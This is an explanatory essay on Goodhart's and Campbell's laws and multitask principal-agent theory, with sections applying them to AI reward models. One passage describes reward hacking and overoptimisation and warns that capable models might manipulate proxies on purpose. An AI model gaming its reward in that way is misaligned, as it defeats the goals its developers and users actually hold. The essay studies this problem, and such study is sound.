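# Incentives When Only Some Outcomes Are Measured: Multi-Task Work, Standardised Testing and What Can Be Delegated to Machines

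## What it means to reward a measured part of a job

Most jobs produce some results that are easy to count and others that would cost too much to count. An employer who ties pay to the countable results usually gets more of them, but may get less of everything else. Social scientists have written about this problem since at least the 1950s, mostly in factories, schools, police forces and government offices. Computer scientists now face it too, because a common way to train a machine is to score its behaviour and adjust it to raise the score.

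The standard example comes from schools. Around 1970 the town of Texarkana, in the southern United States, hired private contractors to give extra lessons to children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) reports that the contractors taught the children the answers to particular questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator discovered this, the contractors replied that the agreed goal was better scores on that one test and that they had achieved it.

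Economists call the school district the *principal*, the party that wants something done, and the contractor the *agent*, the party that does it. The district wanted children who could read and do arithmetic, but it could not observe those abilities directly, so it paid for a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. The *measured dimensions* of a job are the aspects of its quality that affect the reward, and the rest are its *unmeasured dimensions*. In Texarkana the unmeasured dimensions included whether a child could answer a question that was not on the test. *Incentive strength* is how much the reward rises when the measure rises by one unit; on a fixed wage it is zero. An *incomplete contract* is an agreement that does not say what should happen in every circumstance that matters, and the contractors based their defence on an omission of this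 kind.

The district could not tell from the scores alone whether the children had learned anything. It needed an *audit measure*, a second measure of the same goal with no reward attached, such as a different test of the same skills. Suppose scores rise by ten points on the test that determines pay and by three on an equivalent test that does not affect pay. The seven-point difference is *score inflation*, a rise in the score with no matching rise in what the score is meant to measure.

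Teaching the exact questions is an extreme response. A teacher whose pay depends on scores can also teach reading better, as the principal hoped, or take time from music, or drill pupils in the test's format. Campbell noted that people still disagreed about coaching children on similar questions from other tests. There is no sharp line between good teaching and gaming, and giving pupils a second test settles more than arguing about the teacher's motives.

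### Kerr, Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Writers on the subject keep returning to four short statements of the problem, often as if the four were interchangeable. They are not quite.

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an updated version of a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, starts from the premise that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". One of its cases is the claims division of an insurance company, which judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the firm paid too little and kept quiet when it paid too much, so new staff soon learned to pay when in doubt. Merit hardly affected the annual raise, which was 5 per cent for outstanding workers, 4 for nearly everyone else and 3 for the grossly negligent.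 But three absences or late arrivals within six months cost a worker the whole 4 or 5 per cent, and the firm got good attendance.

Kerr's evidence is mostly vivid examples without an audit measure. One example added in the 1995 version comes from Broward County, Florida, where psychiatrists who examined elderly or disabled people for the court received $325 for finding someone incapacitated and $125 for finding someone competent. Of 598 proceedings begun and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. The difference in fees may have influenced the findings, but there is no comparison rate, and perhaps most of the cases that reached a court were clear cases of incapacity.

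Kerr traces such follies to four causes. Managers like simple, quantifiable standards; some parts of a task are easier to see than others; some people who hand out rewards privately want the behaviour they denounce; and some put fairness or morality ahead of efficiency. Only the first two concern measurement, so Kerr's subject is wider than proxies. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. Their reply is strongest where people will do the hoped-for behaviour without being rewarded for it. Kerr accepts that some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about doing their job well, but regards the employer then as "a fortunate bystander".

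Charles Goodhart's statement, also from 1975, came out of central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the quantity of money as a guide for controlling inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement* recounts that Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, had tried with Andrew Crockett to show that the demand for money was predictable, an attempt that failed with the monetary shocks of 1972 and 1973. At a conference in Sydney Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The first-person account in *Goodhart's law* (2018) calls this a "humorous,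 throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Goodhart's law concerns a relationship between two quantities, which can fail even if nobody cheats and the measure stays accurate. A central bank could count the money correctly and find that the count no longer predicted inflation. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the point with wedding rings. Ring sales in April may well predict births a year or so later, but a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would achieve little, since couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. Steele finds Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the Lucas critique, a similar argument by the economist Robert Lucas. Lucas allowed that a forecast could stay accurate after a change of policy if it took account of how people would react.

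Campbell, a social psychologist writing about government statistics, claimed that the more officials rely on a social indicator for their decisions, the stronger the pressure on people to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Both happened in police departments that came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers corrupted the figure by leaving complaints unrecorded until they had solved the crime. They also corrupted the process of justice by arranging lighter sentences for burglars who confessed to other unsolved burglaries, many of which they had probably not committed. Campbell called the evidence "predominantly anecdotal". He noted that the American census and the cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune, and wanted researchers to find out why.

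The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appeared in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the growing official scrutiny of British universities, and adapts a phrase Keith Hoskin used the year before. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes students less as everyone comes to expect one. *Missing the target* (1997), a letter in Times Higher Education, complained that indicators "themselves generate activities" because institutions pour resources into performing well on them.

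Strathern's sentence is the easiest to remember but the hardest to defend as written, because it says that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Goodhart wrote that regularities *tend* to collapse, and Campbell treated corruption as a matter of degree. A test can lose part of its value under pressure and still be worth giving. An audit measure can establish how much it loses, which makes Campbell's version the most useful of the four for research.

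### How a measure fails

People can respond to a reward without falsifying anything and still leave the principal worse off. A professor whose university promotes on publications may write excellent papers and neglect the students. Campbell cites an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The placements were real, but the staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. In what economists call the *multi-task problem*, rewarding one task draws effort away from others that compete for the same time or attention. It arises when tasks are *substitutes*, meaning that effort on one makes effort on the other harder. If they are *complements*, effort on one makes the other easier, so a reward for the measured task can help the unmeasured one. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom later gave this idea its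 standard mathematical form.

Manipulation differs in that the agent raises the measure without doing more of any useful task. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model how people respond when they know the formula used to judge them, as with a credit score. Suppose the formula adds β points for each unit of some characteristic, and overstating the characteristic by an amount *a* costs the applicant (c/2)a². The applicant gains βa from the overstatement, so the best choice is a = β/c, which inflates the score by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, everyone overstates by half a unit, gains one point and bears a cost of 0.5.

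If the lender knows how easily applicants can manipulate their scores, it can subtract one point from everybody and predict as accurately as before. The applicants still waste effort on manipulation, because anyone who stopped alone would look worse than the rest. If some applicants can manipulate their scores more easily than others, subtracting the same amount from everyone will not correct every score.

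A measure can also mislead when nobody has reacted to it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write the measure as M = G + noise, where G is the true goal. Picking the highest values of M therefore selects for lucky noise as well as high G. If true quality and noise vary equally among teachers, a teacher who scores two points above the average is, on average, only one point better than the average teacher. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this form of the problem is the easiest to beat because a statistician can adjust the scores toward the average. The adjustment corrects the forecast, but when the noise varies equally for everyone it doesn't change the ranking, so the district hires the same people. Some of the monetary breakdown may have happened this way, because a bank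 that picks whichever measure of money has looked steadiest should expect it to look less steady afterwards.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the amount of harm depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. They distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. Long-tailed errors, where huge gaps are rare but not negligible, make the strong law more likely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory that does not assume that the error is independent of the goal.

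Manheim and Garrabrant list four variants of Goodhart's law, and they call selection on noise *regressional* Goodhart. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between these two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal variant harder to anticipate. *Causal* Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on the measure, or on something that affects it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal. For example, if a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, their scores on two tests will probably agree less closely than before.

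*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. It includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, after a story, possibly a legend, that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The Texarkana contractors and the credit applicants are also examples of adversarial Goodhart. Diverted effort has no separate entry in the list. It is closest to the cobra effect, since the reward gives the agent a reason to raise the measure in a way the principal had not considered, but a neglected class of students is much harder to notice than a cobra farm.

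### How a machine gets its objective

In *reinforcement learning*, a machine learns from rewards by trial and score. In a situation *s*, it takes an action *a*, and a *reward function* r(s, a) assigns a numerical score to that action in that situation. The training algorithm then adjusts the machine's internal settings so that actions that scored better than expected become more probable and the others less so. Over very many repetitions, the algorithm searches for the way of choosing actions that makes the expected total, r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + …, as large as possible. Aspects of the job that do not affect r have no effect on this total.

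For a board game, or a program that must pass a set of tests, a programmer can write down the reward function. Nobody can write one for a helpful answer or a tactful letter, so developers often train on human preferences instead. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a separate model that scores answers. They fit it so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person will choose. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88 per cent. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. Developers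 can also use another AI in place of the human judges.

The reward model's scores are therefore a proxy for the judges' choices, which are themselves a proxy for the quality of the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example involving length. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training against it will then produce longer answers that are no better. This is the causal variant in Manheim and Garrabrant's list. The extremal variant is also a danger, because the reward model learned from ordinary answers and may score strange ones inaccurately. For that reason, developers commonly penalise the first model for drifting far from its original behaviour. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward in ways that do not serve the goal behind it, or that harm it, and *overoptimisation* means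 pursuing a proxy past the point where the true goal starts to decline. The adversarial variant was not expected in the 2022 paper's own experiments, because the models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. The paper warns that its results might not hold for more capable models, and today's models are far more capable.

Like an employee, a machine responds to what the principal scores, and the score gives neither of them a reason to attend to anything it leaves out. This is an important similarity, but the comparison is doubtful beyond it. An employee wants the wage and can turn the job down, whereas a machine's reward is a number that an algorithm uses to change the machine. The changed behaviour persists after training, when the rewards stop. Employees' tasks compete partly because employees get tired. A machine does not tire, but its tasks may still compete for training time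 or for room in an answer of limited length.

Employees and machines differ most in their motives. Many teachers on a flat salary teach well because they like children or take pride in the work, so a principal who distrusts the available measure can stop tying pay to it and rely on those motives. A machine that starts from random settings has no such motives. A language model is a less clear case, because it picks up habits from an enormous quantity of human writing before it is trained with rewards. Experiments are needed to determine whether those habits serve the same purpose as an employee's conscience.

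### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical model can show that neglect follows from certain assumptions, and which of them it depends on, but researchers need data to estimate how large the neglect is in an actual school. The clearest evidence comes from randomised experiments, in which a lottery decides who gets the incentive, so a later difference between the groups comes from the incentive or from chance. These experiments tend to be short and the payments modest, and they reveal harm to parts of the job that the incentive scheme doesn't measure only if researchers measure those parts separately.

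School and hospital records cover years of real pressure to meet targets, long enough for people to learn how to game them. But governments seldom assign targets at random or introduce them alone, so it can be hard to separate a target's effect from the effects of the money and inspections that came with it. An audit of an algorithm in use compares the quantity the algorithm predicts with another outcome for the same people. It can show very precisely that a proxy was badly chosen, but only for one system at one time.

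Researchers have more control in training experiments on AI systems than in any study of employees. They know the reward exactly, can repeat the training with a different one, and can keep an audit measure completely inaccessible to the system. It is much less certain whether behaviour in an artificial task carries over to a system doing real work for users.

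## The economic model of an agent with several tasks

Most employees' wages do not vary with their measured results. Economists in the 1980s found this hard to explain because their standard model of incentives predicted some kind of bonus in almost every job.

In that model the agent has a single task. The agent dislikes both effort and risk, and results depend partly on luck. Paying for results makes the agent work harder, but it also makes the agent's income less certain, and a risk-averse person accepts an uncertain income only if it is higher on average. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, derives the best compromise. If each unit of effort adds one dollar of output, the best bonus per dollar is

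1 / (1 + r·s²·c″)

where r is the agent's risk aversion, s² is the variance of the luck (the noise in the measure), and c″ is the rate at which further effort becomes more burdensome. All three are positive, so the bonus can be small but never zero. If their product is 1, the agent should keep 50 cents of each extra dollar, and if it is 9, ten cents. A completely fixed wage would require infinite noise or an infinite fear of risk.

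Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, counted the scarcity of incentive clauses in real contracts among the "most puzzling and troubling failures" of principal-agent models. Their main example was home renovation. Builders often finish late, which can badly disrupt a household, and the completion date is easy to observe. Yet home renovation contracts rarely reward punctuality, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Measurement noise can't explain the difference, since the completion date can be measured equally accurately in both cases.

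### Effort, cost and joint surplus

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the agent has several tasks, or one task with several aspects. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each, and these amounts form the *effort vector* t = (t₁, t₂, …). The agent bears a private cost C(t), which rises faster and faster as effort grows. The principal receives an expected benefit B(t), which rises more and more slowly.

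The principal cannot see the agent's effort tᵢ on each task, only a signal xᵢ = tᵢ + noise, where the noise has mean zero and variance sᵢ². A task that nobody can measure is modelled as having noise with infinite variance. Pay is linear in the signals, so with two tasks the wage is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b, where a₁ and a₂ are the incentive strengths and b is the fixed part.

Suppose only the first task carries a bonus. The agent expects to receive a₁t₁ + b, bears the effort cost C(t), and also bears a risk cost of ½·r·a₁²·s², where s² is the noise in the first signal. The principal expects B(t) − a₁t₁ − b. When the two are added together the wage cancels out, which leaves the *joint surplus*:

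B(t) − C(t) − ½·r·a₁²·s²

The fixed part b only divides this surplus between the two parties. Whatever their bargaining power, both can do better by choosing the bonus that makes the surplus largest and then negotiating b. But they can't write effort into the contract. The agent puts effort into each task until the cost of one more unit equals the extra pay it brings, and the principal has to allow for that response when choosing the bonus.

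A straight-line wage looks convenient, but it is a poor choice in the one-task model. As Gibbons recounts, James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that a contract with a sharp drop in pay below some level of output can come close to giving full incentives and full insurance at once. Holmström and Milgrom defended the straight-line wage in 1987 with a model in which the agent works day by day and sees the results accumulate. A sharp threshold then gives the agent a reason to game it, because a seller who meets the year's quota in October has no reason to sell more in November. Under their strong assumptions, the best contract pays the same rate for every unit. They thought the model best suited to piece rates and commissions over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and admitted stretching it beyond that.

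### The best bonus when one task goes unmeasured

The running example is a teacher who can put effort t₁ into basic skills, which a test measures, and effort t₂ into higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The teacher does some of both even on a fixed wage. This effort matters because it is the only effort the teacher will put into higher-order thinking, whereas models with one task could ignore effort that earns no extra pay.

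The best bonus depends on how doing more of one task changes the teacher's cost of doing the other. C₁₁ is the rate at which the cost of one more unit of teaching basic skills rises as the teacher does more of it, and C₂₂ is the same rate for teaching thinking. C₁₂ is the amount by which one more unit of either task raises the cost of a further unit of the other. The tasks are substitutes if C₁₂ is positive and complements if it is negative. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of teaching basic skills and teaching thinking, respectively.

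Now let the school raise the bonus a little. The teacher does more on basic skills, and each extra unit makes teaching thinking more costly by C₁₂. As thinking earns nothing, the teacher cuts it back until the last unit is again no burden, which takes a cut of C₁₂/C₂₂ units. The school therefore gains B₁ from the extra unit of basic skills and loses B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. The cut also gives the teacher some relief, so the burden of teaching basic skills rises at a rate of C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ instead of C₁₁. Putting these two corrections into the one-task formula gives Holmström and Milgrom's result:

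a₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·s²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The table shows the results when B₁, C₁₁, C₂₂ and r·s² all equal 1, with B₁ and B₂ treated as constants. Changes in effort and surplus are relative to a fixed wage.

| Case | Best bonus | Tested teaching | Untested teaching | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks (C₁₂ = 0, B₂ = 1) | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Substitutes (C₁₂ = 0.5, B₂ = 1) | 0.29 | +0.38 | −0.19 | +0.10 |
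| Complements (C₁₂ = −0.5, B₂ = 1) | 0.86 | +1.14 | +0.57 | +0.86 |
| Substitutes, untested skills worth more (C₁₂ = 0.5, B₂ = 3) | −0.29 | −0.38 | +0.19 | +0.10 |

The test is equally accurate in every row, so the other task accounts for the fall in the bonus from 0.86 to below zero. A principal therefore cannot work out how much to pay for arithmetic by looking only at how well the test measures it.

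In the last row, the school would like to pay teachers for *low* scores, to free their time for more valuable work. No school could run such a scheme, because a teacher could collect the money by telling pupils to leave the paper blank. If the agent can lower the measure without effort, the best the school can do is set the bonus to zero and pay a fixed wage. This holds even when the test is perfectly accurate, because setting s² to zero in the last row moves the ideal bonus from −0.29 to −0.50, which is still negative. The result requires the untested task to be valuable and the competition for effort to be fairly strong. With C₁₂ at 0.5, an extra unit of untested teaching must be worth more than twice an extra unit of tested teaching.

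### The home contractor

Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 1 reaches the same conclusion for the builder, under more extreme assumptions. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not aspects of the work such as courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. An hour spent on punctuality tires the builder exactly as much as an hour spent on care, so the tasks are perfect substitutes and the strain on the builder depends only on total hours. Two further assumptions are that the builder is content to work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus, and that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner without the unmeasured work.

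Suppose the builder is willing to work 10 hours, and the value of the job is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on punctuality. On a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to prefer one split to another and will follow the owner's instructions. The owner asks for 5 hours on each, which makes the job worth 25.

With a bonus of one cent for each hour's worth of punctuality, the builder loses a cent for every hour spent on care and saves no effort. The builder therefore spends all 10 hours on punctuality, and the job is worth 10 × 0 = 0. A bigger bonus might lead the builder to work an eleventh or twelfth hour, but these would add no value either. A penalty on punctuality leads the builder to spend every hour on care, which also makes the job worth 0 in this example. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the builder does not mind risk.

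The proposition would explain why commercial contracts differ. Commercial construction is more standardised, and its buyers can specify and check quality, so rewarding punctuality is less risky. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge a rival explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void any agreed date. The difference between commercial and homeowner contracts fits both explanations.

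A one-cent bonus does so much damage because the model assumes that the builder treats the two tasks as perfect substitutes, and real people are rarely so indifferent. Let the cost of long hours be ½(T − 10)², where T is the total, and suppose the builder also dislikes neglecting either task, which adds a cost of (k/4)·d², where d is the gap between the hours on the two tasks. With k = 0.1, a slight dislike, the best bonus for a builder who doesn't mind risk is about 0.05, and it raises the joint surplus from 25 to only 25.06. A bonus of 1 would wipe out the surplus entirely. With k = 1, the best bonus is about 2.2 and the surplus reaches 27.8. A best bonus of exactly zero is therefore a special case, but when tasks are near-perfect substitutes, a bonus can still do little good and a great deal of harm.

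The unmeasured task must also matter a lot. If the value of the job were the *sum* of the hours, the fixed wage would yield 10, while a bonus of 1 would yield 11 hours at an extra cost of ½, for a surplus of 10.5, and the neglect of care would not matter. A later proposition in the same paper replaces "essential" with the milder condition that the agent must produce at least as much by doing both tasks on a fixed wage as he or she could by working on one task alone.

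A good part of the case for weak incentives also depends on assumptions about the worker's character. A builder who disliked every hour of work from the first would do nothing on a fixed wage, and the owner would get zero with or without the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom assume that a worker may take pleasure in working up to some limit. They also assume that the builder follows the owner's instructions about how to divide the time.

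### Measures that are precise and still distorted

George Baker, an economist working on the same problem at about the same time, observed that a measure can be free of noise and still respond to the wrong things. In the model Baker published in 1992, the agent has one job but knows more than the principal about the circumstances of each day, and so works hard on the wrong days. Holmström and Milgrom pointed out that this is mathematically equivalent to having several tasks, with work in each set of circumstances counting as a separate task. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), Baker describes every performance measure by its risk and its distortion.

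Gibbons gives a two-task version that shows how distortion works. Suppose a teacher can put effort t₁ into good lessons and t₂ into drilling pupils in the format of the test. The value to the school is 3t₁ + t₂, and the score is t₁ + 3t₂. There is no noise, and the teacher is indifferent to risk. The teacher's cost of effort is ½t₁² + ½t₂², so more effort on one task does not raise the marginal cost of effort on the other.

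The arrow for value to the school goes three units toward lessons and one toward drill, while the arrow for the score goes one unit toward lessons and three toward drill. The angle between them, about 53 degrees, is the distortion. With a bonus of *a* per point, the teacher supplies *a* units of lessons and 3*a* units of drill. Raising the bonus increases both amounts but keeps their ratio the same, so it cannot turn the teacher's effort toward the school's goal.

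In general, if (f₁, f₂) are the effects of the two efforts on value and (g₁, g₂) their effects on the measure, the best bonus is

a = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (length of f / length of g) × cos θ

where θ is the angle. The ratio of lengths only adjusts for units, as when a test is marked out of 1,000 instead of 100. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case a bonus is useless. In the example the lengths are equal and cos θ is 0.6, so the best bonus is 0.6.

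At that bonus the teacher does 0.6 units of lessons and 1.8 of drill. The school gains 3.6 and the effort costs 1.8, leaving a surplus of 1.8. If the school could choose the effort itself, it would have 3 units of lessons and 1 of drill, for a surplus of 5. The bonus achieves 36 per cent of that surplus, which is the square of the cosine, 0.6. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the share is always the squared cosine when the tasks have separate and equal costs and risk plays no part. A stronger bonus reduces the surplus, to 1 at a bonus of 1.0 and to zero at 1.2. Beyond 1.2, the school and the teacher would jointly be better off with no bonus.

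*Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) includes noise in the single-period version of this formula, where the denominator becomes g₁² + g₂² + r·s². Setting r·s² to 10 in the example halves the best bonus to 0.3 and the share achieved to 18 per cent. A test with the same noise but no distortion would achieve 50 per cent, more than the 36 per cent from the distorted test without noise. A district faces this trade-off when it chooses between a multiple-choice test that any machine can mark consistently and an essay on which examiners disagree, and consistent marking alone doesn't make the multiple-choice test the better choice.

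A measure can be correlated with the outcome an employer wants and still be a poor basis for pay, because what matters is which actions the pay encourages. Gibbons gives the example of a company's accounting earnings and its share price, which may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones. A manager paid on earnings therefore has a reason to neglect the long run, however closely the two have moved together in the past. Kaarbøe and Olsen note that Baker used this reasoning to explain why some school systems test pupils but don't use the scores to motivate teachers. The scores are informative as long as nobody has a reason to drill pupils for the tests. This is close to Goodhart's observation about monetary statistics, but it also explains why a measure can become less informative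 once people are rewarded for it.

Sears, the American retailer, paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. Profits are easy to count, and mechanics increased them by misleading customers into paying for unnecessary work. California officials were preparing to close Sears's repair business across the state when the company abolished the scheme in 1992. Gibbons contrasts this with Edward Lazear's study of a firm that installs car windscreens, where switching from salaries to piece rates clearly raised output. Gibbons regards that job as unusually narrow and easy to monitor, and under the theory strong incentives suit such jobs.

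### When the tasks help each other

The worrying results from Holmström and Milgrom's formula all depend on C₁₂ being positive. When the tasks are complements, C₁₂ is negative and the conclusion reverses. In the third row of the table, a bonus for tested skills also raises untested ones, and the best bonus is larger than it would be if the untested task did not exist.

Budde shows that a distorted measure also does less harm when tasks are complements. In Budde's example, only one of two tasks is valuable, but the measure rewards both equally. The best bonus achieves half of the possible surplus if the tasks are independent, and three quarters if they are complements with the same strength of interaction as in the table. Doing some of the worthless task then makes the valuable one easier, so the principal wants the agent to do a little of it. Budde's formula can also be applied to a measure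 that omits one of two equally valuable tasks, and how well such a measure works as a basis for pay depends on how the tasks interact. The best bonus achieves half of the possible gain over a fixed wage when the tasks are independent, three quarters when they are complements and only a quarter when they are substitutes.

In the formula, tasks count as complements when work on one makes work on the other easier for the agent. It makes no difference whether they reinforce each other in producing value. Basic skills and thinking skills may well be complements in this second sense, since a pupil who can't multiply will not get far with a physics problem. The builder's two tasks were strongly complementary in value, because each was worthless without the other, and this was why the bonus did so much harm.

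Two tasks can also be substitutes over one period and complements over another. A teacher cannot spend the same hour on test practice and discussion. Over a year, though, a teacher who marks many practice papers may learn which pupils misunderstand what, which could make discussions easier to prepare. Theory cannot determine which effect is larger. After giving the general formula, Holmström and Milgrom spend most of their paper on a version in which all tasks compete equally for the agent's attention, and they list the exclusion of complements among its limitations.

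### Weaker incentives, ownership and restrictions

The principal cannot reward an unmeasured task, but can encourage it by reducing the reward for competing tasks, so that the agent gives up less by working on it. MIT Sloan reports Holmström's summary, "Don't incentivize competing tasks", and the advice that low incentives or none may be best for a task that is hard to measure. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes his move from models narrowly focused on pay to a view of the firm as a system with many non-financial instruments.

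Weakening a bonus may weaken the incentive less than the principal expects. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that a teacher on a fixed salary may still teach to the test, because good scores suggest talent and may bring a raise or a better class later. A fixed wage removes the incentive only if nobody will use the results for anything else. In their model, these career incentives can push effort in the wrong direction just as a bonus can. Sometimes the best response is a stronger bonus on the verifiable measure, to draw attention away from something that impresses an employer but has little value.

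In all of these formulas, more noise means a weaker bonus. Prendergast (2000), in *The Tenuous Tradeoff Between Risk and Incentives*, raises a different objection, arguing that uncertainty and pay for output often go together. In a predictable setting, the firm knows what its workers should be doing and can monitor them directly. In an uncertain one, it has to leave decisions to the workers, and it pays them by results to discourage them from misusing that discretion. If Prendergast is right, the r·s² term is a poor predictor of where firms will use bonuses. The multi-task argument is less vulnerable to this objection, because the builder's fixed wage and Gibbons's distorted test did not depend on risk aversion.

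Ownership is another remedy. If a firm owns a lorry and pays its driver by the mile, the driver gains from driving it hard and neglecting its maintenance, and the firm can't easily charge for the wear because it is difficult to value. Under the assumptions of Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 2, the firm should pay an employed driver a fixed wage. A driver who owns the lorry bears the cost of the wear, but may take too much care of the lorry and deliver too little. An owner-driver should therefore have a strong incentive to deliver. This arrangement exposes the driver to more risk, because the driver's income now depends on the lorry's resale value as well as on noisy measures of output. Employment becomes the better choice as noise or the driver's risk aversion grows.

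This fits a pattern in fast food. When Holmström and Milgrom wrote, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties, so they kept at least 90 cents of each extra dollar. Managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives.

A principal that can't pay for a task can instead forbid the alternatives. Suppose each hour of work produces 4 dollars for the firm, and spending t hours on a private errand is worth 6√t dollars to an employee. The employee stays on the errand until another hour of it is worth no more than the commission on an hour's work. With a commission of 1 dollar an hour, the errand takes nine hours. It is worth 18 dollars to the employee but costs the firm 36 dollars in lost output, so the firm should ban it. With a commission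 of 3 dollars, the errand takes one hour, is worth 6 dollars and costs 4, so the firm should allow it.

So the more a worker's pay depends on performance, the more freedom the firm should allow. It might let a salesperson on commission take personal calls but ban them for a clerk on a salary. Holmström and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. They also predicted that people who work from home would depend more on performance pay. The firm bans activities that would take up too much time, even if they are worth more per hour than others it permits.

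The best evidence in their paper on these remedies comes from companies selling electronic components, some of which used their own sales staff in one district and independent agents in another. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that the best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure an individual's sales. This suggests that measurement matters, but it doesn't distinguish between the remedies. A firm may employ its sellers to stop them from selling rival products or to own the customers' goodwill, and Holmström and Milgrom offer both explanations.

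The principal can also divide the job, giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. When the job can't be divided, using more measures may help. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), a study of bonus contracts for managers at car dealerships, found that firms appeared to base the main bonus on the best available measure, judged by its risk, distortion and how easily a manager could manipulate it, and to use other measures to balance the manager's attention across tasks.

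In a more recent model by Chaigneau (2026), firms do best to keep the strong bonus and hire managers who care *more* than the firm does about whatever is poorly measured. The bonus pulls these managers toward the measured results, and their own preferences keep them from neglecting the rest. This could explain why some companies that profess environmental and social goals hire chief executives who believe in those goals but tie little of their pay to meeting them. Kerr thought an employer was merely lucky to have staff who did the right thing without reward, but in this model the employer selects them on purpose. To do that, it needs some way to tell whether a candidate's commitment is real or put on for the interview.

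## Mathematical models of machines given an incomplete objective

Holmström and Milgrom's case for weak bonuses depends on the work people do without a bonus. Many mathematical models of machines assume that the machine does no such work, because it pursues only the objective its designer wrote down. Theorists can then leave out bargaining and risk and concentrate on how bad the result can get if the objective omits something valuable.

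### A world with four attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by L attributes, and a person's true value rises with each of them. Every attribute uses up limited resources, so only some combinations are feasible, and each attribute has a minimum level. The designer gives the machine a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes, which makes the proxy an incomplete contract in the economists' sense. The machine then changes the world in small steps, staying within the feasible combinations, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

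One example is a system that chooses what to show people on a website. The designer values four attributes equally: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to no more than 100. The system's objective is a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality.

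Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 3, and diversity and well-being at 6. Suppose also that every floor is zero and that the two attributes in each pair move together.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare resources run out | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| True value peaks | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
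| Proxy reaches its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

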